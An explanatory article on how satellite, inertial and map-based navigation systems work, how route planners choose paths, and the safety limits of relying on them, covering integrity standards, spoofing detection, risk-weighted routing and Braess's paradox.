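# AI navigation systems and the safety of relying on machine route-planning and guidance

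## How machine navigation works and where it is used

Machine navigation uses sensors and computers to locate a vehicle, choose its route to a destination, and guide or steer it there. Drivers use it in phone apps, airline pilots in flight management systems, ships' officers in electronic charts, and passengers in a growing number of cities in driverless taxis. These systems all do the same four things: find the vehicle's position, store a map, choose a route, and either give directions or operate the controls to follow it.

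An error in an early step carries into the later ones. If the position is wrong, even a good map shows the wrong street. A faultless route search will send a tall truck under a low bridge if the map lacks the bridge's height. The complaint that "the GPS was wrong" can therefore refer to several faults, often unrelated to the satellites. *GPS Accuracy*, a page on the US government's GPS site, lists badly drawn maps, mislabelled businesses, missing roads and wrongly estimated street addresses as common causes when the receiver is working.

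### Finding the position

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo, work by timing radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts where it is and when it sent the message. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would be enough to fix the receiver's position if it had a perfect clock, but it has a cheap one. According to EBSCO's *Global positioning system (GPS)*, a clock error of one millisecond puts the position off by almost 200 miles.

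The cure is to treat the clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite *i*, at known coordinates, the receiver has one equation:

$$\rho_i = \sqrt{(x-x_i)^2+(y-y_i)^2+(z-z_i)^2} + c\,b$$

Here ρ is the measured distance, *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the receiver's clock error, which is the same in every equation because the receiver times every signal with the same clock. Solving for four unknowns (*x*, *y*, *z* and *b*) takes four equations, which is why *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots, gives four satellites as the minimum for a three-dimensional position. The GPS constellation keeps at least five satellites in view everywhere, so a receiver can use the fifth to check the signals. The five equations should agree, and if they don't, at least one signal is bad. This check adds some integrity, which is the extent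 to which users can count on a timely warning when the position is too wrong to use.

*GPS Accuracy* reports that a phone is typically accurate to within 4.9 metres under open sky. Little of that error is in the signal the satellites broadcast. The US government commits to keeping the signal's ranging error to no more than 2.0 metres, 95 percent of the time, and on one day in April 2021 the measured figure was 0.643 metres. The rest of the error comes from the quality of the receiver, the positions of the satellites overhead, and buildings and trees that block signals or reflect them, which lengthens their path. A phone is therefore least accurate in dense city streets, where an error of a few metres can place the driver on the wrong road.

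The signals are also weak by the time they arrive, and anyone with a transmitter can interfere with them. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with radio interference, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing transmits false satellite-like signals that make the receiver report a wrong position or time. Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, makes the same distinction. The two can be hard to tell apart in the cockpit. Garmin's *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), a page from the avionics maker's manual, explains that a spoofer who only partly captures a receiver produces effects much like jamming, while one who captures it fully without being detected causes misleading guidance for as long as the false signals last.

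Spoofing can happen by accident. Maintenance crews use devices that re-radiate GPS signals, and the FAA warns that a faulty one can make an aircraft's main displays show the wrong position with no warning flag. The receiver's consistency check is only partly effective against this because the false signals may agree with each other. An air traffic controller may be the only person in a position to notice the error.

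Inertial navigation uses no outside signal. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, describes the usual arrangement, in which three gyroscopes measure rotation and three accelerometers measure acceleration, all bolted to the vehicle. The computer adds up the rotations to track which way the unit is facing. It uses that orientation to express the accelerations along fixed directions, then subtracts gravity. It adds up the result over time to get velocity, and adds up the velocity to get position. The system must be given its starting position, orientation and velocity.

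The weakness is in the adding up. Suppose the computed orientation is off by a tenth of a degree. A sliver of gravity then shows up as sideways acceleration:

$$9.81 \times \sin(0.1^\circ) \approx 0.017 \text{ m/s}^2$$

If a tilt in the estimated orientation causes an acceleration error of 0.017 m/s², the position error is ½ × 0.017 × 60², or about 31 metres, after one minute and four times that after two. In practice the tilt also grows, so the position error increases faster than this. Woodman measured an average error of more than 150 metres after 60 seconds with a small unit built from micro-machined chips, and traced most of it to noise in the gyroscopes. Adding magnetometers, which correct the orientation by sensing the Earth's magnetic field, cut the error to around 5 metres.

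Those chips are nearly two decades old and newer ones are better, but the same report shows a large gap between cheap and expensive sensors. The laser gyroscope in its comparison had a bias stability of 0.0035 degrees per hour, while the figure for the micro-machined one was as high as 70, or up to 20,000 times worse. Airliners carry the expensive kind, but even so, the rule for long flights, as printed by the FAA (2014), allows a drift of 2 nautical miles per hour on 95 percent of flights of up to ten hours. That comes to 20 nautical miles after a ten-hour ocean crossing. Drift in the first minutes can be faster than this average rate. A draft policy, the FAA's *Installation Guidance for Approved Inertial Navigation Systems*, has manufacturers assume 4 nautical miles of drift in the first half hour after satellite updates stop, unless they demonstrate something better. That accuracy is ample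 over the Atlantic but useless in a mountain valley.

Dead reckoning is the oldest of the three methods. The navigator or computer estimates the current position from the last known position, speed, heading and elapsed time. Johnson, Shea and Holloway note in *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents* that its accuracy depends on the speed input and on wind and current. Even when working correctly, a ship's compass and its log (the instrument for speed through the water) do not register a current that carries the ship and the surrounding water sideways. If a ship steams for four hours across an unnoticed current of 1.5 knots, its reckoned position will be 6 nautical miles from its real one.

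Most serious equipment combines these methods. Satellite fixes correct the inertial drift, and the inertial unit keeps tracking position when the satellite signal is lost. Engineers call this "coasting", and Inside GNSS's *Inertial error propagation* gives jamming as the standard case. Combined systems handle a false signal less well than a missing one, because a false fix can enter the calculation as a correction. The FAA's *Section 2. Performance-Based Navigation (PBN) and Area Navigation (RNAV)* lists the loss of combined GPS-inertial systems among the possible effects of jamming and spoofing.

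### Holding a map

Navigation software represents a road map as a network. *DuETA* (2022), a paper on the Chinese service Baidu Maps, defines this network as a directed graph, a set of road segments with connections between any two that meet at a junction. "Directed" means that a connection can run one way only, which allows the graph to represent one-way streets. Each segment carries road attributes, which are recorded properties such as surface, width, clearance height or closure. In Google's network of some 200 million points, the attributes include distance, surface condition, speed limit, road type and a travel time predicted from past traffic, according to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). A route search can use only recorded attributes, so it treats a bridge with no recorded height as having no height limit.

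Navigation data is checked more carefully in aviation than in driving. An aircraft's navigation database holds waypoints, which are named positions in latitude and longitude, and the coded procedures for each airport. The FAA sets out checks that a pilot should make before using a waypoint. On the ground, the pilot confirms that the database is in date and that its supplier has published no warning about the waypoint. In the air, the pilot compares the waypoint names letter by letter with the printed chart and checks that the points are in a sensible order. Pilots may not build an approach to a runway by typing in coordinates. Car drivers have no comparable protection. Their maps change without notice, and they can check them only against what they see through the windscreen.

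At sea, a ship's GPS position may be more accurate than the chart used to navigate. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2002 warning from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) that surveyors had made many charts using position fixes less accurate than GPS. A navigator can therefore know the ship's position to within metres while the chart misplaces a rock by much more. NOAA also noted that some mariners had begun to take riskier routes, closer to charted hazards, because they felt sure of where the hazards were.

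Driverless taxis use their maps to find their position as well as for information about the road. Waymo, the American company that runs the largest such service, makes its own maps. Staff drive a car fitted with sensors down every street, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, builds a three-dimensional picture. Processing then adds speed limits, lane lines and the location of signals (Waymo, 2020). The taxi finds its position by comparing what its sensors detect with this stored picture. Waymo's *Building maps for self driving car* (2016) put the accuracy at 10 centimetres, far finer than a phone's, and the company still describes the method as an alternative to relying solely on GPS, whose signal can fade. The method greatly reduces the harm jamming can do, but because positioning depends on the map, keeping the map current matters more than it does for a phone.

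### Choosing a route

Once the map is a network and each link has a weight, the system chooses a route by finding the path with the lowest total weight. The weight is usually travel time, but it can also be distance, fuel or tolls. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published the standard method in 1959, and it is short enough to do by hand.

A driver wants to get from A to F in a network of six junctions, A to F. The links run both ways, with these times in minutes: A–B 7, A–C 3, B–C 2, B–D 4, C–E 9, D–E 2, D–F 5, E–F 4. The method keeps a best-known time for every junction, starting with zero for A and no time for the rest. It then repeatedly picks the junction with the lowest time that is not yet final, makes that time final, and checks whether going through this junction gives any neighbour a shorter time.

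| Junction the search settles | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0 min) | 7 | 3 | – | – | – |
| C (3 min) | 5 | 3 | – | 12 | – |
| B (5 min) | 5 | 3 | 9 | 12 | – |
| D (9 min) | 5 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| E (11 min) | 5 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| F (14 min) | 5 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

From A, the search reaches B in 7 minutes and C in 3. C has the lowest time, so the search settles it first. Going through C cuts the time to B to 3 + 2 = 5 minutes and reaches E in 12. The search settles B next and reaches D in 9 minutes. From D, it reaches F in 14 minutes and cuts the time to E to 11. It then settles E, but reaching F through E would take 15 minutes, so F's final time is 14. Tracing back which junction gave each best time produces the route A–C–B–D–F. This route is certain to be the quickest because any unexplored path to the lowest unsettled junction must first pass through another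 junction at least as far from A, and since no link takes negative time, that path cannot be quicker.

A low bridge over the link between B and D would block a tall truck starting at A. If the map includes the bridge's clearance and the device has the truck's height, the software removes that link before it searches, and the best route becomes A–C–E–F at 16 minutes. If either height is missing, the search still calculates correctly but returns the 14-minute route under the bridge.

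A continent has too many junctions to search quickly this way, so services prepare the network in advance. A common technique is the contraction hierarchy, which removes unimportant junctions one by one and adds shortcuts that preserve the shortest distances. According to *Parallel Contraction Hierarchies Can Be Efficient and Scalable* (2024), the technique dates from 2008, Google Maps and many other systems use it, and it can answer queries orders of magnitude faster. In the example, the software could remove B and add a 6-minute link from C to D. A search from both ends then finds A–C–D–F, still 14 minutes, with fewer junctions to visit. As *Shortest Path and Distance Queries on Road Networks* (2012) explains, each shortcut is tagged with the junction it replaced, so the software can expand C–D into C–B–D before showing the driver the route.

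In aircraft and ships, the computer plays a smaller part in choosing the route. An airline crew generally loads a route that the flight's planners have already filed, and a ship's officer plots a passage as a series of waypoints. The computer stores the plan and, on a ship, checks it against the chart for hazards.

### Which parts are machine learning

Everything described so far can work without machine learning, in which software gets its behaviour from fitting examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Conventional programs calculate positions, search networks and fly between waypoints, and an engineer can trace why they gave a particular answer. Learned components supplement these programs.

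*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google predicts the travel time of a route that another system has proposed. The model groups road segments of 50 to 100 metres into chains of about 20. It uses current speeds and averages for that time of day and week to predict each chain's travel time at several points up to an hour ahead, because traffic may change before the driver reaches the end of the route. A wrong arrival time loses the driver only minutes. Once in service, the model cut the share of badly wrong arrival times by more than 40 percent in cities such as Sydney.

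Learned route preferences change which roads a navigation system recommends. People weigh travel time against steep hills, bad surfaces and places that feel unsafe. The method in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* uses trips that people actually made to infer weights for each road link that would give those trips the lowest total. It calculates and stores these weights once, in advance, so that a conventional graph search can use them to find routes. In worldwide tests for driving, its route exactly matched the driver's whole route in 49.6 percent of cases, compared with 42.8 percent for a method based on travel time and hand-written penalties. These figures measure agreement with drivers, and they reflect safety only as far as drivers' own choices do. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so some of what the model learned as preference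 may be drivers following directions from the previous version of the app.

The newest learned layer handles requests in ordinary language before the route search begins. In March 2026 Google added Ask Maps, which runs on its Gemini models. Daniel (2026), in *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini*, gives the example of a user who is heading for the Grand Canyon and two other sights and asks for stops along the way. The reply includes directions, arrival times and tips from other visitors, such as how to find a hidden hiking trail. In August, when the feature reached Australia, Google's *Ask Maps is rolling out in Australia* (2026) reported that people were using it to plan a scenic three-hour motorcycle ride. A language model that proposes stops influences the route before the search compares any alternatives. Gemini also analyses street-level and aerial photographs so that the map can show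 features such as medians and landmarks.

Driverless cars use machine learning in nearly every part of the driving system. Waymo's *Most experienced urban driver* (2021) already listed perception, prediction of other road users' behaviour, and planning as learned. Slides by Tsui (2026), *ML at Waymo*, show that these parts have since become more closely merged, with one large model taking in camera, lidar and radar data and the car's own recent history. One component fuses the sensor readings, another combines vision with language, and a third produces driving actions and predictions about other road users. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reported that the design pairs fast and slow "thinking" for predicting behaviour. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), the same underlying model also powers the simulator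 that tests the driving software and the critic that grades it. Sharing a model makes improvement quick, but it leaves open whether a gap in that model could affect both the driving software and the critic, which is a problem for anyone who has to certify the system.

### The equipment, and how it guides or steers

A phone app gives directions through spoken instructions and a line on a screen. It uses one cheap satellite receiver, a few motion sensors and a data connection. Google Maps takes in over 5 million traffic updates a second, according to Daniel, and drivers contribute more than 10 million reports a day of problems such as crashes and roadworks. Navigation devices for trucks work the same way, but the driver can enter the vehicle's height, weight and load, and the maps include the road attributes needed to plan a route for that vehicle. An ordinary car app gives a truck driver the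 same directions it would give a car driver.

An airliner's flight management system consists of sensors, receivers and computers with a navigation database. It stores the route and sends guidance to the pilots' displays and the autopilot. It normally determines position from GPS or from distances to two or more ground radio stations, and it also uses inertial units. The FAA sets the required accuracy by route. On many departures and arrivals, the aircraft must stay within 1 nautical mile of the intended path for 95 percent of the flight time. The computer starts turns before a waypoint so that the aircraft does not overshoot the next leg. Commercial operators must also carry two independent navigation systems, or a main system and an independent backup that will get the aircraft down safely. The FAA requires this independence throughout the system, so two receivers feeding a single computer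 do not count as two systems.

Large merchant ships carry an electronic chart system (ECDIS), an approved display that shows the ship's position on a digital chart and checks the planned route for hazards. Smaller vessels use less formal equipment. Johnson and colleagues mention a fishing boat with a crew of three that had a radar, an echo sounder, an autopilot, a watchkeeper's alarm, two GPS plotters and a separate GPS receiver. An autopilot can follow a planned route as well as hold a compass course. One model from the 1990s, the NACOS 25, steered along a programmed track and used GPS to correct for wind, current and sea. When satellite data stopped, it switched to dead reckoning, sounded a warning for about a second, displayed "DR", and kept steering.

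Track-following of this kind is a feedback loop. The computer measures how far the vehicle's reported position is from the planned line, steers towards the line, and measures again. If the reported position is drifting, the autopilot will take the ship steadily off the planned line while the screen still shows the ship on it.

A driverless taxi carries far more equipment than any of these because it must also respond to things on the road that no map shows. The sixth-generation design that Waymo (2024) announced had 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and a set of external microphones, with overlapping views out to 500 metres. It uses several kinds of sensor because they fail in different ways. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights but work less well in rain or when dirty. Lidar supplies its own light and measures distance directly. Radar keeps working in severe weather, and the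 microphones can pick up a siren before the vehicle comes into view. The system began driving with nobody at the wheel in February 2026, carrying employees and their guests. Waymo (2026) reported that its fleet had already driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, in more than ten major cities. The car plans its route before the trip starts, as a phone does, and changes it when road conditions differ from what the plan assumed.

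An automated car works only within the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its system is approved. Engineers call this set the operational design domain. A phone navigation app has no equivalent limits and will give directions even in a blizzard, because the driver decides whether to set out.

### Three relations between person and machine

What a navigation error does depends heavily on who is holding the controls, and there are three basic arrangements.

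In the first arrangement, the machine gives directions and a person decides whether to follow them. When a phone app gives an instruction to turn left, the car turns only if the driver turns it. The driver can look out of the window and refuse a bad instruction, so safety depends on the driver's willingness to do both.

In the second arrangement, the machine steers while a person supervises. Examples include an aircraft autopilot coupled to a flight management system, a ship's autopilot in track mode, and a car that keeps its own lane and speed while the driver watches. An error takes effect immediately and continues until someone notices it. The person now checks the machine instead of steering, and people check poorly when errors are rare. Checking a machine less than its actual reliability warrants is called automation complacency.

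In the third, the machine steers alone. A driverless taxi has no one aboard with the duty or the means to take over. Remote staff may assist by answering the vehicle's queries or suggesting a path, without steering it directly, but the vehicle usually has to request this help. It must therefore detect for itself that something is wrong or that it has reached its operating limits, and then respond safely.

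The relation between a person and a navigation system depends on how the person uses it, so it can change while the equipment stays the same. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand along the displayed route moves from supervising the system to taking its advice, though the computer and the route are unchanged. Waymo deliberately moves its software in the other direction, toward less human involvement. In July 2026 its sixth-generation system was driving a new vehicle type, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board, a phase that Waymo (2026) describes as validation for running the cars without one.

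## What calculation can show about position errors and route risk

Before anyone travels, engineers can calculate how often a receiver may be badly wrong without warning, how a small chance of disaster should affect the choice between two roads, and what happens to traffic when every driver gets good advice. The answers are precise, but they account only for the errors that someone thought to include.

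### Accuracy and integrity

Accuracy describes how large a receiver's error usually is, while integrity describes how reliably it warns of the rare errors that make it unsafe to use. A receiver that is right to within a metre on 9,999 days and off by 300 metres on the next, with no warning, is very accurate but unfit to guide a landing. A much less accurate receiver could be safer if it reliably warned the pilot when its position was too inaccurate to use.

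A receiver cannot measure its own error. If it could, it would subtract the error and have the true position. It instead calculates a bound on the error. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) explains how this works for EGNOS, a network of ground stations that checks GPS signals and sends corrections and error bounds to aircraft by satellite. The American equivalent is the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS).

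The receiver bounds its position error with a distance called the protection level, which it recalculates during flight. The probability that the true error exceeds this distance should be tiny, typically about one in ten million. Horizontal and vertical errors have separate protection levels. The alert limit is the largest error that a given operation can tolerate without a warning, and it is fixed by the rules for that operation. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the receiver must declare the guidance unavailable. The time to alert is the longest the warning may take to reach the user once the error exceeds the alert limit.

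Integrity risk combines these into one probability, that the error exceeds the alert limit and no warning comes in time. For a satellite-guided approach to a runway, the international requirement is:

$$P(\text{error} > \text{alert limit and no warning in time}) \le 2 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per approach}$$

That is one approach in five million.

### One approach with the published figures

The limits come from Annex 10, a standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and they tighten as the aircraft nears the ground. Amendment 95, which applies from 26 November 2026, is about definitions of area navigation and related terms, according to a notice from Fiji's aviation authority (CAAF, *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Vol I*, 2026).

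| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert | Permitted integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean crossing | 7.4 km | none | 5 minutes | 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | none | 10 seconds | 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Approach with vertical guidance (APV-I) | 40 m | 50 m | 10 seconds | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 35 to 10 m | 6 seconds | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |

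An airliner can descend through cloud on the last of these. The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System* (2025) says the satellite version looks and flies like a conventional instrument landing and can bring the aircraft down to 200 feet (61 metres) at qualifying airports. There the pilot must see the runway or climb away. The system has six seconds to raise an alarm, during which an aircraft flying at 140 knots on a three-degree slope covers about 430 metres and loses about 23 metres of height.

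Suppose the receiver calculates a horizontal protection level of 15 metres and a vertical one of 28. Both are within their limits of 40 and 35, so the approach continues. Then a solar storm disturbs the ionosphere, a charged layer of the upper atmosphere that delays satellite signals, and the vertical protection level rises to 38 metres. The receiver must withdraw the 200-foot guidance, although the reported position may still be accurate to within a metre. The dangerous case is when the true vertical error grows to 45 metres while the protection level stays at 28, because the display shows nothing unusual.

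Measured errors are usually far smaller than the calculated bounds. The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) covers the last three months of 2025. In the contiguous United States, 95 percent of vertical errors were within limits that ranged from 0.84 metres in Salt Lake City to 1.69 in Miami. The vertical protection level was higher, and its 99th percentile ranged from about 20 metres in Kansas City to 31 in Los Angeles. Most of that gap exists because the protection level has to cover very rare errors as well as ordinary ones. At Barrow in northern Alaska, the 99th percentile of the protection level was almost 34 metres, just inside the limit, and the 200-foot service was available 98.93 percent of the time.

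The system can therefore also fail by withdrawing guidance too often. A receiver that never gave a position would have perfect integrity, so ICAO has a separate requirement for continuity, which allows a chance of 8 × 10⁻⁶ of losing the service in any 15 seconds of an approach. The European Union admits that EGNOS misses this target. For the core of Europe, it commits only to a chance below 10⁻⁴, which could be twelve times too high. At that limit, about one in a thousand approaches lasting 150 seconds would lose guidance. ICAO lets countries publish the approaches anyway if they take local precautions. The availability and continuity maps also leave out days of strong geomagnetic activity, which is when pilots most need them. On one such day, 2 October 2025, the FAA recorded nearly four hours of reduced 200-foot service over Canada.

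ICAO's *Proposals for the Amendment of Annex 10, Volume I* (2010) explains why the vertical limit can be as loose as 35 metres when the aircraft is only 61 metres up as the pilot decides whether to land. The stricter limit, 10 metres, matches the performance of the radio beams that guide a conventional instrument landing. The 35-metre limit comes from an analysis showing that an aircraft with a constant error of that size would still clear obstacles, partly because the pilot reads the decision height from a barometric altimeter, which does not depend on the satellites. But that analysis covered only obstacles. In limited trials, errors under 15 metres consistently gave acceptable touchdowns, while larger ones could leave the crew attempting to land with an unusually high rate of descent.

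A 20-metre error can therefore spoil a landing without breaching the alert limit. To address this, ICAO also requires that system failures cause a vertical error above 15 metres no more than once in 100,000 approaches. The standard's main remaining protection in the last few seconds is a pilot who can see the runway and correct the descent.

An airport authority would need about 15 million approaches in a row without a failure to be 95 percent confident, from experience alone, that the failure rate is no higher than one in five million. That is too many for a practical test, and the same arithmetic makes it slow to prove a driverless car safe by counting miles. Engineers can instead calculate the risk by multiplying together the chances of smaller events that they can measure, but the result is only as reliable as the list of events.

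### How a receiver catches one bad signal

A fifth satellite allows a consistency check, which is easiest to follow on a railway, where position is a single number. Suppose a train is 4,000 metres along a straight track. Two radio beacons lie to the west, at –5,000 and 0 metres, and two to the east, at 10,000 and 14,000 metres. An error in the train's clock adds 100 metres to every distance the train measures.

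| | All signals good | One signal faulty | All four false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to beacon at –5,000 m | 9,100 | 9,100 | 9,400 |
| Distance to beacon at 0 m | 4,100 | 4,100 | 4,400 |
| Distance to beacon at 10,000 m | 6,100 | 6,160 | 5,800 |
| Distance to beacon at 14,000 m | 10,100 | 10,100 | 9,800 |
| Western pair differ by (should be 5,000) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Eastern pair differ by (should be 4,000) | 4,000 | **3,940** | 4,000 |
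| Position from the two inner beacons | 4,000 | 3,970 | 4,300 |

The train finds its position by subtracting the distance to the beacon at 10,000 from the distance to the beacon at 0, adding 10,000 and halving the result. The subtraction cancels the clock error. When one eastern beacon reads 60 metres too long, the difference between the two eastern readings is wrong, and the receiver raises an alarm. It would need a third eastern beacon to identify which reading is wrong. Satellite receivers have the same limit, and need a sixth satellite to identify the bad signal and carry on without it.

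In about 2010, an FAA expert panel described one way to run the check in an aircraft. The receiver calculates its position from all the satellites in view, then recalculates it leaving out each satellite in turn. If leaving one out changes the position by more than a set threshold, that indicates a fault. Ordinary noise will cause false alarms if the threshold is too low, so designers start with the false alarm rate they can accept. For a receiver that is the aircraft's main means of navigation, that is fewer than one in 100,000 hours.

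The panel also gave the sum behind the standard check. GPS had been suffering about three signal faults a year across all its satellites, which works out at roughly 10⁻⁵ per satellite per hour. For the whole set of satellites in use, designers assume 10⁻⁴ per hour, and they require the check to miss no more than one fault in a thousand:

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

This assumes that only one satellite is faulty at a time. The assumption is reasonable for an approach with a limit of 556 metres, because two satellites are very unlikely to develop errors that large together. The panel was less willing to rely on it for vertical errors of 15 to 35 metres, where much smaller faults matter and less is known about how often they occur together.

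### Why coordinated false signals pass the check

In the last column of the railway table, a spoofing attacker has lengthened both western distances by 300 metres and shortened both eastern ones by 300. The two distances in each pair still differ by the right amount, so the train calculates a position 300 metres from its true one with no sign of an error.

The general case takes two lines of algebra. Near any given position, the receiver's measurements *y* depend on its position and clock error *x* through a table of geometry *G*, plus errors *e*:

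$$y = Gx + e$$

The receiver finds the *x* that best fits the measurements and tests the remaining mismatch. If an attacker chooses errors of the form *e* = *Gδ*, the measurements become *G*(*x* + *δ*). The position then moves by *δ* and leaves no mismatch to detect, so a tighter threshold does not help. Multiplying 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻³ no longer applies either, because 10⁻⁴ is the rate of breakdowns rather than attacks, and the chance of missing the fault when the false signals are well matched is close to one instead of 10⁻³.

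Innocent faults can do this too. The satellites' broadcast positions depend on an estimate of the Earth's orientation in space. The FAA panel warned that if the GPS control centre used a wrong estimate, the signals from every satellite would be consistent with one another but give a position that was wrong relative to the ground. A network such as EGNOS or WAAS could catch that error because the exact positions of its ground stations are known. It would not catch a spoofer near the aircraft, since the stations would still be receiving genuine signals. The European Union lists spoofing among the conditions that may degrade EGNOS and says that none of them compromises integrity. That claim is fair for jamming, which leaves the receiver without a position, but hard to accept for spoofing.

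Comparing the satellite position with a source the attacker does not control, such as inertial navigation or a ground radio beacon, can reveal spoofing. Comparing one satellite system with another, as the panel suggested, works only if the attacker imitates just one of them. Real spoofing is often cruder than the algebra shows it could be. EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, lists sudden time shifts and odd differences between ground speed and airspeed among the symptoms.

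### Putting danger into the cost of a route

Aviation limits its risk directly. A road planner that searches for the lowest total cost can handle danger in another way, by adding it to the cost. Route A takes 40 minutes. Route B takes 34, but with a 1 percent chance of stranding the car for 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes. Its expected cost is:

$$34 + 0.01 \times 1440 = 48.4 \text{ minutes}$$

Route A is better by 8.4 minutes. The routes break even when the expected delay on B equals the six minutes it saves, which happens when the chance of getting stuck is 6 ÷ 1,440, or about 0.42 percent (one in 240). B is the better choice only if the chance is lower than that.

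Suppose nobody has recorded that part of route B is a dirt track that floods. A planner that treats missing data as harmless sets the chance of getting stranded to zero, gets 34 minutes and picks B. The search works correctly, but the planner has treated an unknown risk as no risk. The missing road attributes found in real accidents can cause harm in this way. A better planner would use the record of similar roads. If one trip in 200 on unsurveyed tracks ended with a stranded car, B's expected time would be 34 + 0.005 × 1,440 = 41.2 minutes, and the planner would pick A, even with no data on this particular track.

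The change is easy to make when the chances of getting stuck are small, because a planner can then add expected delays link by link, like driving times, and use an ordinary graph search. Finding those chances is harder, since maps record surfaces and widths far more often than how many cars got stuck.

The 48.4-minute average for route B also doesn't match any individual driver's trip. Out of a hundred drivers, ninety-nine arrive six minutes early and one is stranded for a day. Someone travelling with a small child, or without water in a desert, has good reason to demand a risk of being stranded well below one in 240.

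### Whether deaths and delays share a scale

If the bad outcome on route B is a death, the calculation has to treat a life as equal to some number of minutes, and many people think no such number exists. If a million drivers each save six minutes, they gain more than eleven years in total. Yet it seems wrong to say that this could make up for killing one of them, because no single person gets the eleven years.

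However, a planner's recommendations imply a value for a life even if nobody states one. If B saves six minutes and adds a one-in-a-million chance of death, recommending B implies that a life is worth less than six million minutes of driving time, or about 11.4 years, and recommending A implies that it is worth more. A planner that put safety strictly first, however much time that took, would send drivers on an hour's detour to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk, and would usually advise them not to drive at all. Few drivers would use it, because they accept small risks to save time.

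A cap avoids some of this by having the planner discard every route above a fixed level of danger and pick the quickest of the rest. The alert limits work this way, since an airline cannot accept a higher integrity risk to save fuel. Someone still has to judge how much risk is tolerable, but regulators can do so openly, and the planner cannot relax the limit to save a few minutes on a given trip. A cap works badly near the limit, where a trivial difference in risk can rule out a road. For most trips, it is probably sensible to cap serious danger and weigh lower risks against travel time.

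Neither method addresses the more troubling part of the objection, that the person who saves time may not be the one who runs the risk. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an article from the Swiss National Science Foundation, reports on a team at the University of St. Gallen that wants apps to give drivers more information about each route and let them choose. Eve Schade, a doctoral student, imagines a lorry driver choosing between a fast route through a quiet residential area and ten more minutes in a traffic jam. This respects the driver's judgement, but the children on the residential street have no say. The article also says that routing counts only the driver's time. That is too strong for Google Maps, whose learned weights also reflect drivers' dislike of steep or rough roads, but they still leave out residents' preferences.

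### When the best advice for each driver is worse for all

Even where nobody is in danger, advice that is good for each driver can produce a bad result overall. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published the classic demonstration in 1968.

Suppose 3,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city every morning by one of two routes. The northern route starts with a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars using it, and continues on a wide road that always takes 40 minutes. The southern route has the same kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road carries 1,500 cars and everyone's trip takes 15 + 40 = 55 minutes.

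Then a navigation app finds a two-minute lane that joins the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second. The first driver to try it takes 15 + 2 + 15 = 32 minutes and saves 23. The app correctly recommends the lane to everyone. Once all 3,000 drivers use it, each narrow road takes 30 minutes and the trip takes 30 + 2 + 30 = 62, seven minutes longer than before. Yet no one can gain by going back, because either old route would now take 30 + 40 = 70 minutes. Economists and computer scientists call this selfish routing, in which each driver takes the quickest route given what the others are doing.

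The lane does harm only when too many drivers use it. The average trip is shortest, at about 53.9 minutes, when 800 drivers use the lane and the rest split evenly between the old routes. The average stays below 55 minutes until 1,600 drivers are using the lane. An app with few users could therefore help everyone a little, but the same app could make the morning commute worse once most people had installed it. Holding the number at 800 would mean sending 2,200 people on a 59-minute trip while the others took 40 minutes. Most of the app's users would be getting advice that was bad for them, and they would soon switch to a competitor.

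How much harm selfish routing can do depends on the roads and the number of drivers. The computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that if delay rises in a straight line with traffic, as it does here, selfish routing makes total travel time at most a third longer than the best possible. Real roads can jam much more abruptly, and then the bound does not hold. In this example, the lane lengthens everyone's trip only when between about 2,530 and 7,600 people are travelling. With 1,000 drivers, it cuts the trip from 45 minutes to 22.

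The St. Gallen team searched English-language news for trouble caused by navigation systems on real roads and found 90 incidents between 2010 and 2023. Half of the traffic disruptions in the reports were jams, and another third were heavy vehicles passing through. In a Swiss example from the SNSF, Easter holiday traffic blocks the A13 motorway at San Bernardino, and navigation systems send cars into the surrounding villages, where residents can no longer get through. Towns usually respond by closing a street or banning a turn. Closing the lane in Braess's network would bring back the 55-minute trip, but a real town usually has another lane, and the team's Gian-Luca Savino says that the cars move from one neighbourhood to the next.

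This shows that apps move traffic and that this harms the people living beside the new route, but not that Braess's paradox is at work. The diversion through the villages might save drivers time overall, and newspapers have little reason to report the days when a diversion worked. To test for the paradox, researchers would have to measure travel times on the motorway and every road around it, with and without the app's diversions, at similar levels of traffic.

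### Errors outside the model

A proof about navigation covers only the faults on its list, and the FAA panel acknowledged that such a list is hard to complete. Among the faults that could affect many satellites at once, the panel included corruption of the value of pi or the speed of light stored in a control computer's memory. It set aside a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ per approach for all multi-satellite faults combined, assumed that the aircraft would detect none of them, and divided the rest of the permitted risk among other causes.

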